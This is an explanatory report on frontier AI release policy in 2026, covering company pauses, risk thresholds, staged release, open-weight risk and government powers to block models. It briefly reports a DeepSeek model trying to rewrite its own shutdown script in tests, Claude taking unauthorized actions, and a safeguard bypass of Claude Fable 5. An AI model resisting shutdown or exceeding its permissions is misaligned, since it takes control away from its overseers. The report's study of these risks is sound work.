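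Anthropic decided on 30 November to pause the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, although it had continued to update its Mythos and Fable models in recent months. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* attributes the postponed launches to safeguards that are too weak to prevent misuse. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* reports that the company also postponed the full internal use of one frontier model.

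The postponed launches follow the logic of a framework, since the company found a gap in its safeguards and is waiting until it has closed it. The six-week delay in training the next model is a different kind of precaution, as Amodei says no incident prompted it. He says the company is using the time to move more than 100 technical staff to safety projects and better protect its model weights. UNN reports that staff have found and fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in Anthropic's internal systems. That is more than most pauses achieve, though it is unclear from the count how many were serious.

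Anthropic will extend the training delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, a condition outsiders cannot check. The company used a stricter condition in the summer, when it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old job. If Anthropic published similar criteria for the training delay and the release pause, others could judge whether it ended them because it was ready or because it was losing customers.

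### What does a capability threshold measure?

A company's framework may be a poor guide to risk even if the company follows it exactly. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity and risk analysis. They find that most thresholds are qualitative. A phrase such as "meaningful uplift" identifies a real concern, but two companies could interpret the same test result differently and both claim to have followed their policies.

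Their deeper criticism is that a capability is a source of risk, but the harm also depends on how many people try to misuse the model, how often they try, and how well their targets are defended. In an invented example, ten people a year attempt an attack, each with a 0.1% chance of success, so one attack succeeds every 100 years on average. A model that makes success 2.8 times as likely raises this to one every 36 years. A threshold of 2.8 times treats this case the same as one in which 1,000 people a year make the attempt and the model raises the number of successful attacks from one a year to almost three.

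Jackson and colleagues want thresholds that state a probability of harm. They compare two ways of calculating that probability, both of which team members helped develop. One traces particular attack scenarios step by step. The other builds a network of the factors that make an attack more or less likely, including defences. Either method would make it easier for experts who disagree to see which number they dispute.

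A risk model would still depend on judgement, spread over many inputs. Past attacks are rare and poorly recorded, so analysts have to ask experts for estimates. Most current risk models also assume that their inputs are independent, so with ten inputs, analysts ignore any connections within 45 pairs of inputs. Comparing the risk with that in a world without AI is also getting harder, because attackers use AI in ways that nobody records.

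Anthropic has moved away from strict thresholds for a related reason. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model it assessed under version 3 of its policy. According to *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of that assessment, the company put less weight on whether a model had crossed a threshold and more on its overall judgement of the risk. The model got close to the top score on many of the tests, so those tests could no longer show how capable it was. Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. An overall judgement can take in more evidence than a single threshold, but it is harder for outsiders to tell when a company has broken its own rule.

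### Companies as judges of their own models

The company that runs the tests usually also interprets them, and it loses money if it decides against release. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, and its valuation reached $2 trillion on the first day before falling to about $1.3 trillion. Scripps News describes the company as under pressure to keep its safety values while managing Wall Street's expectations. The people who decide whether a result is "sufficiently far" from a threshold know how much money each month of delay costs the company.

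Companies do sometimes make large sacrifices. Amodei says that Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger cybersecurity safeguards. He says the delay probably used up a significant part of a lead of several months. His account is plausible but self-interested. It is also hard to generalize from such cases because the public hears about models a company holds back but seldom about borderline results it chose to read as safe.

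Some of the tests need checking too. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* summarises a paper in which Anthropic criticises common testing methods. A model may refuse a harmful request and then comply after several follow-up questions, so a test with a single question would miss the problem. Companies increasingly use AI models to grade the answers, and these graders can favour models from the same developer. A company that chooses its own tests and graders can therefore get a reassuring result without anyone intending to mislead.

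Nobody appears to have published an independent study of how often companies follow their frameworks when making release decisions. Counts of what companies disclose are the nearest substitute. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that only Anthropic, out of seven companies, had reported a controlled trial of how much its model helps people with bioweapons. Outsiders therefore had little evidence with which to check the other six companies' judgement on that risk, although those companies did not necessarily break a promise, since their frameworks may not have required such a trial.

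### The pledge to pause

A company can also change its framework before the framework requires a major sacrifice. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February, dropped the pledge to pause, and the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Instead, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, it promised to put safeguards in place, publish its safety evaluations and explain how it was handling the risks.

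Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued in the policy that if one developer paused while others moved ahead without strong safeguards, the result could be "a world that is less safe", because the least careful companies would set the pace. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change by Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky, adds that the company had always reserved the right to revise its commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Amodei has since defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

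The argument about competition has some force, but it depends on Anthropic being more careful than the companies that would overtake it, and every developer can believe that about itself. If they all reason this way, none of them will pause. OpenAI's conclusion, that the rules should cover every developer, is more useful. Anews reports that the company cited the competitive disadvantage of its own pause in September as a reason for common standards.

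TheZvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely saw the policy change as a broken promise, and that some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. GovAI thinks it is better, on balance, for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave in place a commitment it will not follow. But it also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding anything in return.

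In 2023, Anthropic promised to define the next safety level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that the company had removed this promise before it released Opus 4. It also found that Anthropic's main list of policy changes left out the removal, though a marked-up document linked from the same page showed it. Anthropic replied that its current policy did set capability thresholds for ASL-4, but the original promise had also included detailed warning tests, which the policy lacked.

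Revisions can improve a framework. A later version of the same policy gave the trust the power to request outside reviews, and a company that could never change its framework would be stuck with tests that no longer suit newer models. But Anthropic alone decides which changes to make, and it knows when a commitment is about to become hard to keep. If changes took effect only after a fixed notice period, and never applied to a model already in training, the company would keep most of its flexibility but would find it harder to rewrite a commitment when it is about to affect a decision.

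Anthropic's pause in November shows that a company can hold back models without a binding pledge, but it leaves people outside the company with less to rely on. The old pledge depended on whether adequate safeguards were in place, which an outsider with access could at least have investigated. The new one, in Amodei's November essay, depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe. He writes that he believes AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

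## What can be learned from releasing a model in stages?

A company that cannot tell from its tests whether a model is safe can give access to a small group, watch what happens, and then decide whether to admit a larger one. OpenAI made this approach, called staged release, widely known in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that continued whatever text a user gave it.

### GPT-2, from February to November 2019

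OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but published only the smallest of its four versions, with 124 million parameters. It feared that people would use the largest, with 1.5 billion, to write fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. It published the version with 355 million parameters in May, the one with 774 million in August and the largest in November. In the meantime, it shared the larger versions privately with a few research groups.

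OpenAI wanted to know whether readers found GPT-2's text convincing, whether propagandists could adapt the model, whether software could recognise its output, and whether anyone was misusing the versions already published. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the model's texts. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of 10, the next largest 6.72 and the largest 6.91. A team at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could train the model to write in support of their ideologies. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the largest version's output. Its staff found people discussing misuse in public forums, but no strong evidence of actual misuse.

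OpenAI gave the small gain from 6.72 to 6.91 as a reason for publishing the largest version. But the 6.72 was the score of a version OpenAI itself had published three months earlier, and the gain over the May version was more than four times as large. The problem of small steps adding up can therefore arise within a single staged release.

The lack of known misuse was also weak evidence, because OpenAI could not see what people did with downloaded copies, and a competent propagandist would not discuss their work in a public forum.

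Many AI researchers thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger to get attention, and complained that they could not check its claims without the model. In an essay for *The Gradient*, Hugh Zhang urged OpenAI to publish the model. He argued that people had learned to distrust doctored photographs because everyone knew about Photoshop, and would learn to distrust machine-written text in the same way.

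The critics were probably right about GPT-2, which is not known to have done much damage. But OpenAI could not have known that in February, and the delay gave outsiders time to study the model. A stronger objection is that the delay held back the technology for only about six months. In August 2019, two computer scientists from Brown University published their own copy of the largest version, trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. OpenAI released the original more than two months later, as its last stage.

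### Planning a stage as an experiment

OpenAI did not commit in advance to stopping the next release of GPT-2 if it saw a particular result. Without such a commitment, a developer can find a reason to continue, whatever happens. The table shows a plan for a hypothetical model that operates office software for its users.

| Who gets access | What the developer measures | What stops the next step | Shortest useful length |
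|---|---|---|---|
| 200 staff | Actions that go beyond the user's instructions | Any such action that the monitoring missed | 2 weeks |
| 5,000 customers, drawn by lot from a waiting list | Lost data and costly mistakes | More serious mistakes than among customers still waiting, who use the old model | 6 weeks |
| 100,000 members of the public | Attempts at misuse, and harmless requests that the filters block | A method of misuse that works and that the filters cannot stop | 3 months |
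| Everyone | Rare harms and slow changes in users' habits | There is no next step, but the developer can restrict or withdraw the model | No fixed end |

The lottery in the second row makes the stage a proper experiment. If the developer gave access to its most eager customers first, any difference between them and the others could come from the customers rather than the model. Drawing names from a waiting list adds little delay, because the developer would have made most people wait anyway.

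A stage has to last long enough for a harm to happen and for the developer to learn of it. Suppose a faulty spreadsheet written by the model causes a loss after a month, and the customer needs another two weeks to trace the cause. The model would then look safe after a two-week stage, however many customers took part.

Developers also need a large comparison group to detect harms that are common for other reasons. If 10% of people are lonely anyway and a companion app raises this to 11% among its users, a developer would need almost 15,000 people with the app and as many without it for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

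### How many uses does it take to see a rare harm?

Suppose a harm occurs once in 10,000 uses on average, and nobody could mistake it for anything else. Each use then has a 0.9999 chance of passing without harm, so the chance that *n* uses all pass without harm is 0.9999 multiplied by itself *n* times. To have a 95% chance of seeing the harm at least once, the developer needs this number to fall to 0.05:

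*n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.9999) ≈ 29,956

If a model causes harm in one of every 10,000 uses on average, the developer needs about 30,000 uses to have a 95% chance of seeing the harm at least once. Dividing three by the rate of harm gives this estimate. If the developer stops at 10,000 uses, it has a 37% chance of missing the harm. If it notices only a tenth of the harms that happen, it needs about 300,000 uses.

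The same calculation shows how large the next stage can be. After 30,000 uses without harm, the developer can be fairly confident that the rate of harm is no higher than one in 10,000, but it could be just below that. A next stage with ten times as many uses could therefore cause about 30 harms, and one with a thousand times as many could cause about 3,000. Those numbers may be acceptable if each harm is a lost file. If each is a death, even a tenfold increase is reckless without other evidence of safety, and if a single case could start an epidemic, no sequence of stages is a safe way to measure the rate.

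This arithmetic assumes that all uses are alike. But 30,000 uses might come from 100 people who each use the model 300 times. If the harm depends on the person, and only one person in 10,000 would cause or suffer it, there is a 1% chance that the group includes such a person. In that case, the developer should count people instead of uses. If it has screened its first users and admitted only trustworthy ones, it will learn almost nothing about deliberate misuse from watching them, however long the stage lasts.

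### Mythos Preview, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon

In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, many of which maintain or defend widely used software, so that they could find and repair weaknesses before attackers had anything comparable. Anthropic said at the launch that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws. Models of this class became generally available in June.

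This stage could show how well the model found flaws in real software and how many false alarms it raised. It could show little about what strangers would try to do with the model, because the people with access had every reason to use it as intended. Anthropic had to learn about misuse from testers who attacked its safeguards. The main benefit was probably the software repairs, which reduced the harm that a later release could do. A delay for repairs is useful even if nobody learns anything new about the model.

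With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI restricted functions as well as users by making the public version refuse advanced cybersecurity tasks. This divides the risk sensibly, since millions of people can try the ordinary functions while a small group tries the dangerous ones. However, users may find ways around the refusals, so the public stage also tests whether this safeguard works.

OpenAI planned to widen access from the first organisations to paying ChatGPT users over a few days. If 100 organisations each sent 1,000 requests a day, they would reach 30,000 uses in a little over seven hours, so a company of this size can collect enough uses quickly. A few days are enough to catch a fault that shows up at once, but not a break-in that the victim discovers a month later.

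Google also restricted initial access to Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on 30 September 2026. In all three cases, the companies told the public more about who would get access than about which results would have stopped them from expanding it. Outsiders can learn from a stage only if the developer publishes what it measured, including the faults it found and corrected.

### The costs of letting some people in first

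A limited release protects the public while it lasts, but gives the first users an advantage. A bank with early access can fix its software while a smaller bank waits for access, and attackers may turn to the smaller one. The developer chooses the first users, so it can favour its largest customers and call the choice a safety measure.

Open-weight models give everybody else one way to defend themselves. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that the systems that stopped this attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, of the risk-management nonprofit SaferAI, calls that overstated. He says ransomware gangs can change their tactics in a week, faster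 than hospitals can.

Hugging Face is an AI company with skilled engineers, so its experience is a poor guide to what a hospital could do with the same model. A hospital mostly needs its suppliers to fix its software and somebody to install the fixes. A head start for defenders can give suppliers time to write the fixes, but it helps the hospital only if it lasts until they are installed.

Rivals also catch up during a slow release. Amodei says Anthropic's delay with Mythos used up much of its lead. A company that expects to lose its lead has a reason to shorten the stages.

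### Open weights are the last stage

The developer of a hosted model such as Mythos Preview or Astra can withdraw it after any stage. OpenAI could not withdraw GPT-2, because each public stage released weights that people could keep. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* gives a more harmful example, the image model Stable Diffusion 1.5. After its release, people discovered that it could produce sexual images of children. The model was eventually taken down, but copies still circulate widely.

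The developer therefore has to gather evidence about an open-weight model before releasing it. Some of that evidence can come from offering the model as a hosted service first. This shows how the model behaves with many ordinary users, but only with the developer's filters in place, and people with bad intentions may wait for the download. The developer also has to test the model in the form such people would use.

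The simplest such test removes the filters around the model. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), an outside evaluation found that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's safeguards and 12% with them. Testing only the hosted version would have underestimated the downloaded version's rate by a factor of more than three.

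Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) states that DeepSeek commissioned and paid for the evaluation, but that the fee did not depend on the results and DeepSeek did not review or change the findings. That is a better arrangement than METR had with OpenAI, which had to approve METR's text before publication. The timing was less useful. The numbers in DeepSeek's version names are usually dates, and if 0813 stands for 13 August, the assessment appeared 15 weeks after the model.

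### Training a model to be dangerous before publishing it

Removing the filters is not enough, because people can also train a downloaded model further, either to stop it refusing requests or to improve its performance in a dangerous field. OpenAI tested both kinds of training before it published gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which OpenAI calls malicious fine-tuning.

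The researchers acted as a skilled and well-funded attacker might. They trained gpt-oss to comply with harmful requests and then to do as well as possible on biology and cybersecurity tasks. The altered model did worse in both fields than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its High level. It was slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models, but it was not much of an advance on what people could already download. OpenAI released gpt-oss on the basis of this evidence.

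The second comparison measures marginal risk, which is the risk gpt-oss adds beyond that of other open-weight models. The first comparison adds a separate requirement that gpt-oss stay below the High level. If other open-weight models had already passed that level, gpt-oss could have matched them without adding any risk, but it would still have failed the first comparison.

The test can only show what a good team could do with the model in the summer of 2025, but people will still have the weights when training methods have improved. A safety margin for open weights therefore has to cover the model's whole useful life. In the earlier invented example of a warning line, a model became dangerous at a score of 80, and the margin allowed 6 points for error and 6 for three months of progress. If users of a downloaded model improved it by only half a point a month, two years would add 12 points.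 With the 6 points for error, the margin would have to be 18, so the developer should not publish a model that scored above 62.

### DeepSeek's policy of 3 December 2026

DeepSeek has built its reputation on models that anyone can download. In July 2026, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, called openness an unshakeable principle that applied even to the strongest models, according to AiF's *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой*, which relies on Russian retellings of a meeting with investors. Five months later, the company published the *DeepSeek AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary*, which allows it to withhold the weights of its strongest models.

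Under DeepSeek's policy, approval to offer hosted access to a model does not authorise publishing its weights, according to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026). The company assesses each model for risks of cyberattacks, chemical and biological dangers, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains that DeepSeek classifies the model separately in each area because a model that is unremarkable on average can still be among the most dangerous in one of them.

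| Level | Ability in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before it publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Its standard procedures |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed ones | A comparison with DeepSeek's red lines, protective measures, tests without filters, and approval by its ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Documented evidence of a sufficient margin of safety below the red lines |

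IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* reports that at L2 the company must also consider releasing the model in stages. Inc. Russia reports that if the company cannot show a sufficient margin at L3, it may delay the release, substitute another version or limit particular abilities. The ethics committee has at least seven members, and the people who evaluate a model must be independent of those who manage its release.

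This puts the burden of proof on the developer at the point where a mistake becomes permanent. It is also a clear change in DeepSeek's practice. *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for 'frontier risks'*, a 2025 South China Morning Post article, reported that the company tested its models for such dangers without publishing the results. When DeepSeek released V3.2 that December, the publication Transformer found no mention of safety tests in its documentation. Under the new policy, the documentation of future models must state which risks DeepSeek evaluated and why it decided to publish.

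The levels depend on what other companies have released, so a model's level can fall without the model becoming any safer. Suppose a DeepSeek model scores 80 in cybersecurity, above both the best open-weight model (75) and the best closed one (78), which puts it at L3. If a closed model then scores 90, the DeepSeek model drops to L2. If another company publishes weights that score 82, the DeepSeek model drops to L1, and DeepSeek can release it under its standard procedures. Withholding it would by then prevent little harm, but if several companies all followed this rule, they could still raise the total risk step by step.

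The red lines could prevent this if they were fixed and applied at every level. But ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek sets them by expert judgement instead of numerical limits, and has not promised to publish its full analysis of the safety margin for L3 models. Outsiders will know that DeepSeek thought the margin was sufficient, but not how wide it was.

The tests without filters also cover less than OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss. They show what a model can do as downloaded, but not what a determined group could get it to do with further training. A company that reserves the right to withhold its best models should run both kinds of test.

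Actualno, a Bulgarian news site, reports that the Chinese developers Alibaba and Tencent have instead released advanced models with a reduced ability to carry out cyberattacks. It also cites an October 2026 count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found that only 3.6% of 857 models from nine leading Chinese AI companies had published safety test results. Many of those models were probably too weak to pose much risk, so the count is a poor measure of danger, but it does show how unusual DeepSeek's promise to publish its reasons is.

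### Keeping the option to restrict

Governments have to make a similar choice for all open-weight models at once. In July 2024, the NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, found too little evidence either to restrict the publication of these models or to rule out restrictions permanently. It recommended that the government keep the option of restricting them and build the capacity to do so, in three steps.

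1. **Collect evidence.** The government would support audits and research and keep a list of specific risks. For each risk, it would choose indicators that give early warning, a threshold for each indicator, and possible responses. Closed models would be the main early warning, because open-weight models tend to reach the same abilities later.
2. **Evaluate it.** Officials would compare the indicators with the thresholds, and judge how much risk open weights add. They would also measure what the NTIA calls the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model's first having an ability and an open-weight model's having it too.
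3. **Act on it.** If the added risks clearly outweighed the added benefits, the government could require a licence before release, allow hosted access only, or make platforms remove the weights. It could also leave the model alone and control something further along, such as the physical materials that an attacker would need.

The NTIA warned against relying on a model's size as an indicator. Llama 3 8B has about a ninth as many parameters as the older Llama 2 70B but outperformed it on several benchmarks. A size threshold set between the two would have covered only the weaker model.

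The government has built part of the first step. The NTIA expected the AI Safety Institute to do this work. Its successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests some closed models by agreement with their developers and published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025. Researchers outside government now measure the runway. Evidence is still not linked to action, since no federal agency appears to have published thresholds that would lead to a restriction on open weights. The White House's voluntary review covers certain closed models for cyber risk, but The Next Web reports that it does not yet extend to open ones.

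An option has value only if somebody can use it in time. The NTIA thought restrictions on weights should require significant evidence of risk, but it recognised that they work best when imposed before an open-weight model has the ability in question. The evidence would therefore have to come from closed models, and officials would need to have agreed on a response before a model crossed the thresholds. If they started drafting rules only then, the weights would probably be published before they finished.

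### How much time does restriction buy?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. Hong and colleagues published their biology trial six months after its last session. If a similar trial began the day a closed model was released and took as long to publish, people could download an equally capable model before the results appeared. In Gan's scenario, the necessary safety research takes at least 17 months.

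The four-month lag is an average across many abilities, and the lag in a particular field could be much longer or shorter. Companies can also tune a model to do well on the benchmarks used to measure the lag, which makes it look shorter than it is. A government or company that relies on the lag should measure it separately for cybersecurity and biology, just as DeepSeek's policy sets separate levels for each.

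If only one company withholds its weights, it delays public access by less than the full time that open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Suppose DeepSeek would match a closed model after four months and the next open-weight developer would match it after six. If DeepSeek withheld its weights, the public would wait two more months to download an equivalent model. A longer delay would require other developers to withhold their weights too.

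The Chinese government could require them to, but there is little sign that it will. Observers have predicted a crackdown since January 2025, yet the open releases have continued (Webster, 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models*). In July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for China to encourage open source.

The value of a few extra months depends on how people use them. The makers of a web browser can fix a flaw and send the update to most users within weeks, so briefly restricting a model that finds such flaws could prevent many attacks. Hospitals with old equipment may need years to fix theirs. For biological weapons, four months might be enough to finish a screening system that sellers of synthetic DNA had already begun to install, but not to pass a law and build one from scratch.

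## What happens when a government can hold up a release?

A developer can withhold its own model without permission, but a government that wants to delay a company's model needs legal authority, evidence of danger and staff who can judge that evidence. In June 2026, the US government held up three models from two American companies without a law written for the purpose. It relied on voluntary cooperation and export controls, which restrict the goods and technology that foreigners may receive.

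### Thirty days of voluntary access

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The order, which the White House published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told several agencies to design a procedure for models with advanced hacking abilities:

1. A developer can ask whether its new model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and the defence of military networks, decides this with the help of a classified test of cyber abilities.
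2. If the model counts, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
3. The government and the developer choose those partners together, partly to help operators of critical infrastructure protect themselves.

The 30 days end when the first partners get the model. If the partners then use it for two months before the public launch, officials have about three months between first seeing the model and that launch.

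Trump had called off the signing of an earlier draft on 21 May, saying it could weaken America's lead in AI. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, that draft allowed up to 90 days of access, and some industry officials had pushed for 14. The Next Web reports that the 90-day review would have been mandatory. But BGR lists only two notable differences between the two texts, and neither is a change from mandatory to voluntary, so the draft may have been less strict than The Next Web suggests.

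Thirty days is long enough to run automated tests of hacking ability. It is much too short for a trial like the one with novices in a biology laboratory, but the order doesn't ask for biological tests.

The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing or clearance before release. This does not rule out an official blocking a model. Another clause preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws, so a developer could cooperate fully with the voluntary procedure and still receive a binding order under one of those laws. A third clause gives companies no right to enforce the order in court.

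### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, 9 June. The two shared an underlying model. Fable had stronger filters and was for general use, while only selected organisations could use Mythos. That Friday, the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone.

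Export controls fit this situation badly because they depend on who receives a technology, and a chatbot company doesn't usually know its users' nationality. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide to the order by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises developers to consider whether they now need to find out. Until they can, the only practical way to obey an order to exclude foreigners is to exclude everybody.

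The government had learned of a way to bypass some of Fable's safeguards against misuse. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that officials feared hostile actors would exploit such a weakness. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic disputes that the evidence justified the order and says officials had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow bypass. The demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass.

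Anthropic's argument about marginal risk is convincing for the flaws in the demonstration. But a demonstration shows only the least that a technique can do. Someone with more time or a more interesting target might have got more out of Fable than out of the older models. To settle the question, testers would have to try the technique on harder targets and compare Fable's results with those of its competitors.

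The two sides disagreed about this even though they had tested the model together. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), private organisations and Anthropic's own staff together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, though Anthropic warned at the launch that somebody probably would eventually. The government therefore had a chance to examine the safeguards before the launch, and it ordered the withdrawal three days afterwards.

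Anthropic says the letter arrived at 5:21 pm on the Friday and gave no specific details of the security concern. The company may have had some informal warning. Bove cites a Politico report that the administration had asked Anthropic to take Fable off the market voluntarily, and that Amodei had resisted. Bove doesn't date those requests, and asking a company to withdraw a product is different from explaining what is wrong with it.

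Anthropic described the withdrawal's effect on its customers, saying that the model had reached hundreds of millions of people. It added that if the government applied the same standard to every company, new releases would essentially stop, because no developer can prevent all narrow bypasses. Officials seem to have said little in public about these effects. The withdrawal answers the doubt about whether a company would switch off a hosted model once many businesses depended on it. Anthropic reportedly refused when asked, but switched the model off on the day it received the order.

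### What changed before access returned

The government relented in two steps. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter described by Fortune (2026) that talks had "yielded significant progress". He allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to certain trusted partners, and more than 100 American companies and federal agencies got access. On 30 June, the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned worldwide the next day.

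DW reports that Lutnick's second letter tied this decision to promises by Anthropic, including one to proactively look for security problems and deal with them. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards* explains that Fable came back with new usage limits and an additional filter that might block some harmless requests. Anthropic also agreed to more testing with the government before future releases and began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for judging how serious a bypass is.

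The extra filter doesn't show whether the government was right about the danger, because a company that is losing customers every day will accept a filter to get its product back, whether or not it believes the filter is necessary. To judge the order, an outsider would need to know what the bypass could do before and after the change.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

The delay to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 caused less disruption. At the government's request, OpenAI began with a limited preview on 26 June, and it received clearance for a wide launch on 8 July. The 12-day delay interrupted nobody's work because the public had never had access to the model.

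A government can intervene before or after a launch, and the resulting losses differ. Suppose that holding up a new model causes 1 unit of loss a day, while withdrawing one that people already use causes 3. In this invented example, a 12-day hold on every model causes a loss of 12 units per model. A 19-day withdrawal causes a loss of 57, but if officials withdraw only one model in ten, the average is 5.7 units per model. Withdrawals therefore cause less loss overall unless officials need them for more than about 21% of models.

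The calculation leaves out any harm that happens before the withdrawal, and it doesn't apply to open weights, which nobody can withdraw.

Executive Order 14409 gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* gives the deadline as 1 August. The administration completed the framework in August but did not publish it.

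There is a reasonable case for keeping part of the review process secret. If the NSA published its test, developers could tune their models to it, and attackers would learn which abilities the agency considers most useful. But rules on how long officials may take and how a company can challenge their decision contain no information about hacking, so the administration could have published them and classified the rest.

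### Four ways to block a model

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It does not approve models before launch, but it can demand documents, test a model itself, and then ask the developer to add safeguards or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

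The most detailed proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July. Anthropic began showing lawmakers its own draft in October. The table compares the two proposals with the June controls.

| | US export controls, June 2026 | EU AI Act | FRONTIER Act (bill) | Anthropic's draft bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Existing powers over exports | A law in force; the Commission decides | A new law; the commerce secretary decides | A new law; a federal judge decides |
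| Standard of evidence | None announced | The restriction must be "necessary and appropriate" | A finding of imminent catastrophic risk; a preliminary one is enough at first | Foreseeable and imminent danger of over 50 deaths or severe injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Time limit | None announced; 18 days in practice | None fixed | 45 days, then up to 90 at a time | Not reported |
| Publication of reasons | Not required | The developer gets reasons, but the public may not | Required for final orders, with redactions | Court rulings are normally public |
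| Appeal | Very limited | The EU's courts | A hearing in the department, and a court after a final order | A higher court |

American law exempts most export-control decisions from the usual court review of agency actions, so Anthropic had little choice but to negotiate. The Commission must hear from a developer before it acts, normally allowing at least ten working days, unless the matter is too urgent.

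Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can ask for safeguards against a systemic risk only if its evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. Oddly, the Act doesn't repeat that condition for restricting or recalling a model, which is the harsher measure. European courts would still require the Commission to act proportionately, but the Act doesn't specify how much evidence a recall needs.

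Amodei's plan for mandatory testing and auditing does not fit into the table because nobody has turned it into a bill, and its standard of evidence, deadlines and appeals would depend on the drafting. Requiring tests also does not by itself give a government the power to block a release. Anthropic's October draft would require developers to test their models and publish the findings, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, but a bad result would stop a release only if a judge agreed that disaster was imminent. Amodei's November essay sets conditions on further advances, which puts more of the burden of proof on the developer than his company's draft does.

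### The June case under the FRONTIER Act

Congress can judge the FRONTIER Act partly by asking what it would have changed in June. The text that Lori Trahan's office published as the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lets the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. If Lutnick had used this power against Fable on 12 June, the case could have gone like this:

1. **12 June.** Lutnick issues a provisional order. It states a preliminary basis, describes the source of the danger and lists the conditions for ending the order. If he thinks the danger leaves no time to warn Anthropic, he has to explain that in writing.
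2. **15 June.** By this date, four committees of Congress have the order and its preliminary basis.
3. **22 June.** This is Anthropic's last day to ask for a hearing. At the hearing, it can see all the information Lutnick relied on, and he has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
4. **22 July.** If Anthropic applied on the last day, Lutnick must decide by now.
5. **27 July.** The provisional order expires unless he has replaced it with a final one, which requires a written finding and lasts up to 90 days. He can renew it, but only with a new finding each time.

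Under the bill, Anthropic would have known what the government thought was wrong and what would fix it, instead of having to work this out in negotiations. The bill also allows narrow orders, for example against one use of a model or one group of users, which might have made a worldwide shutdown unnecessary.

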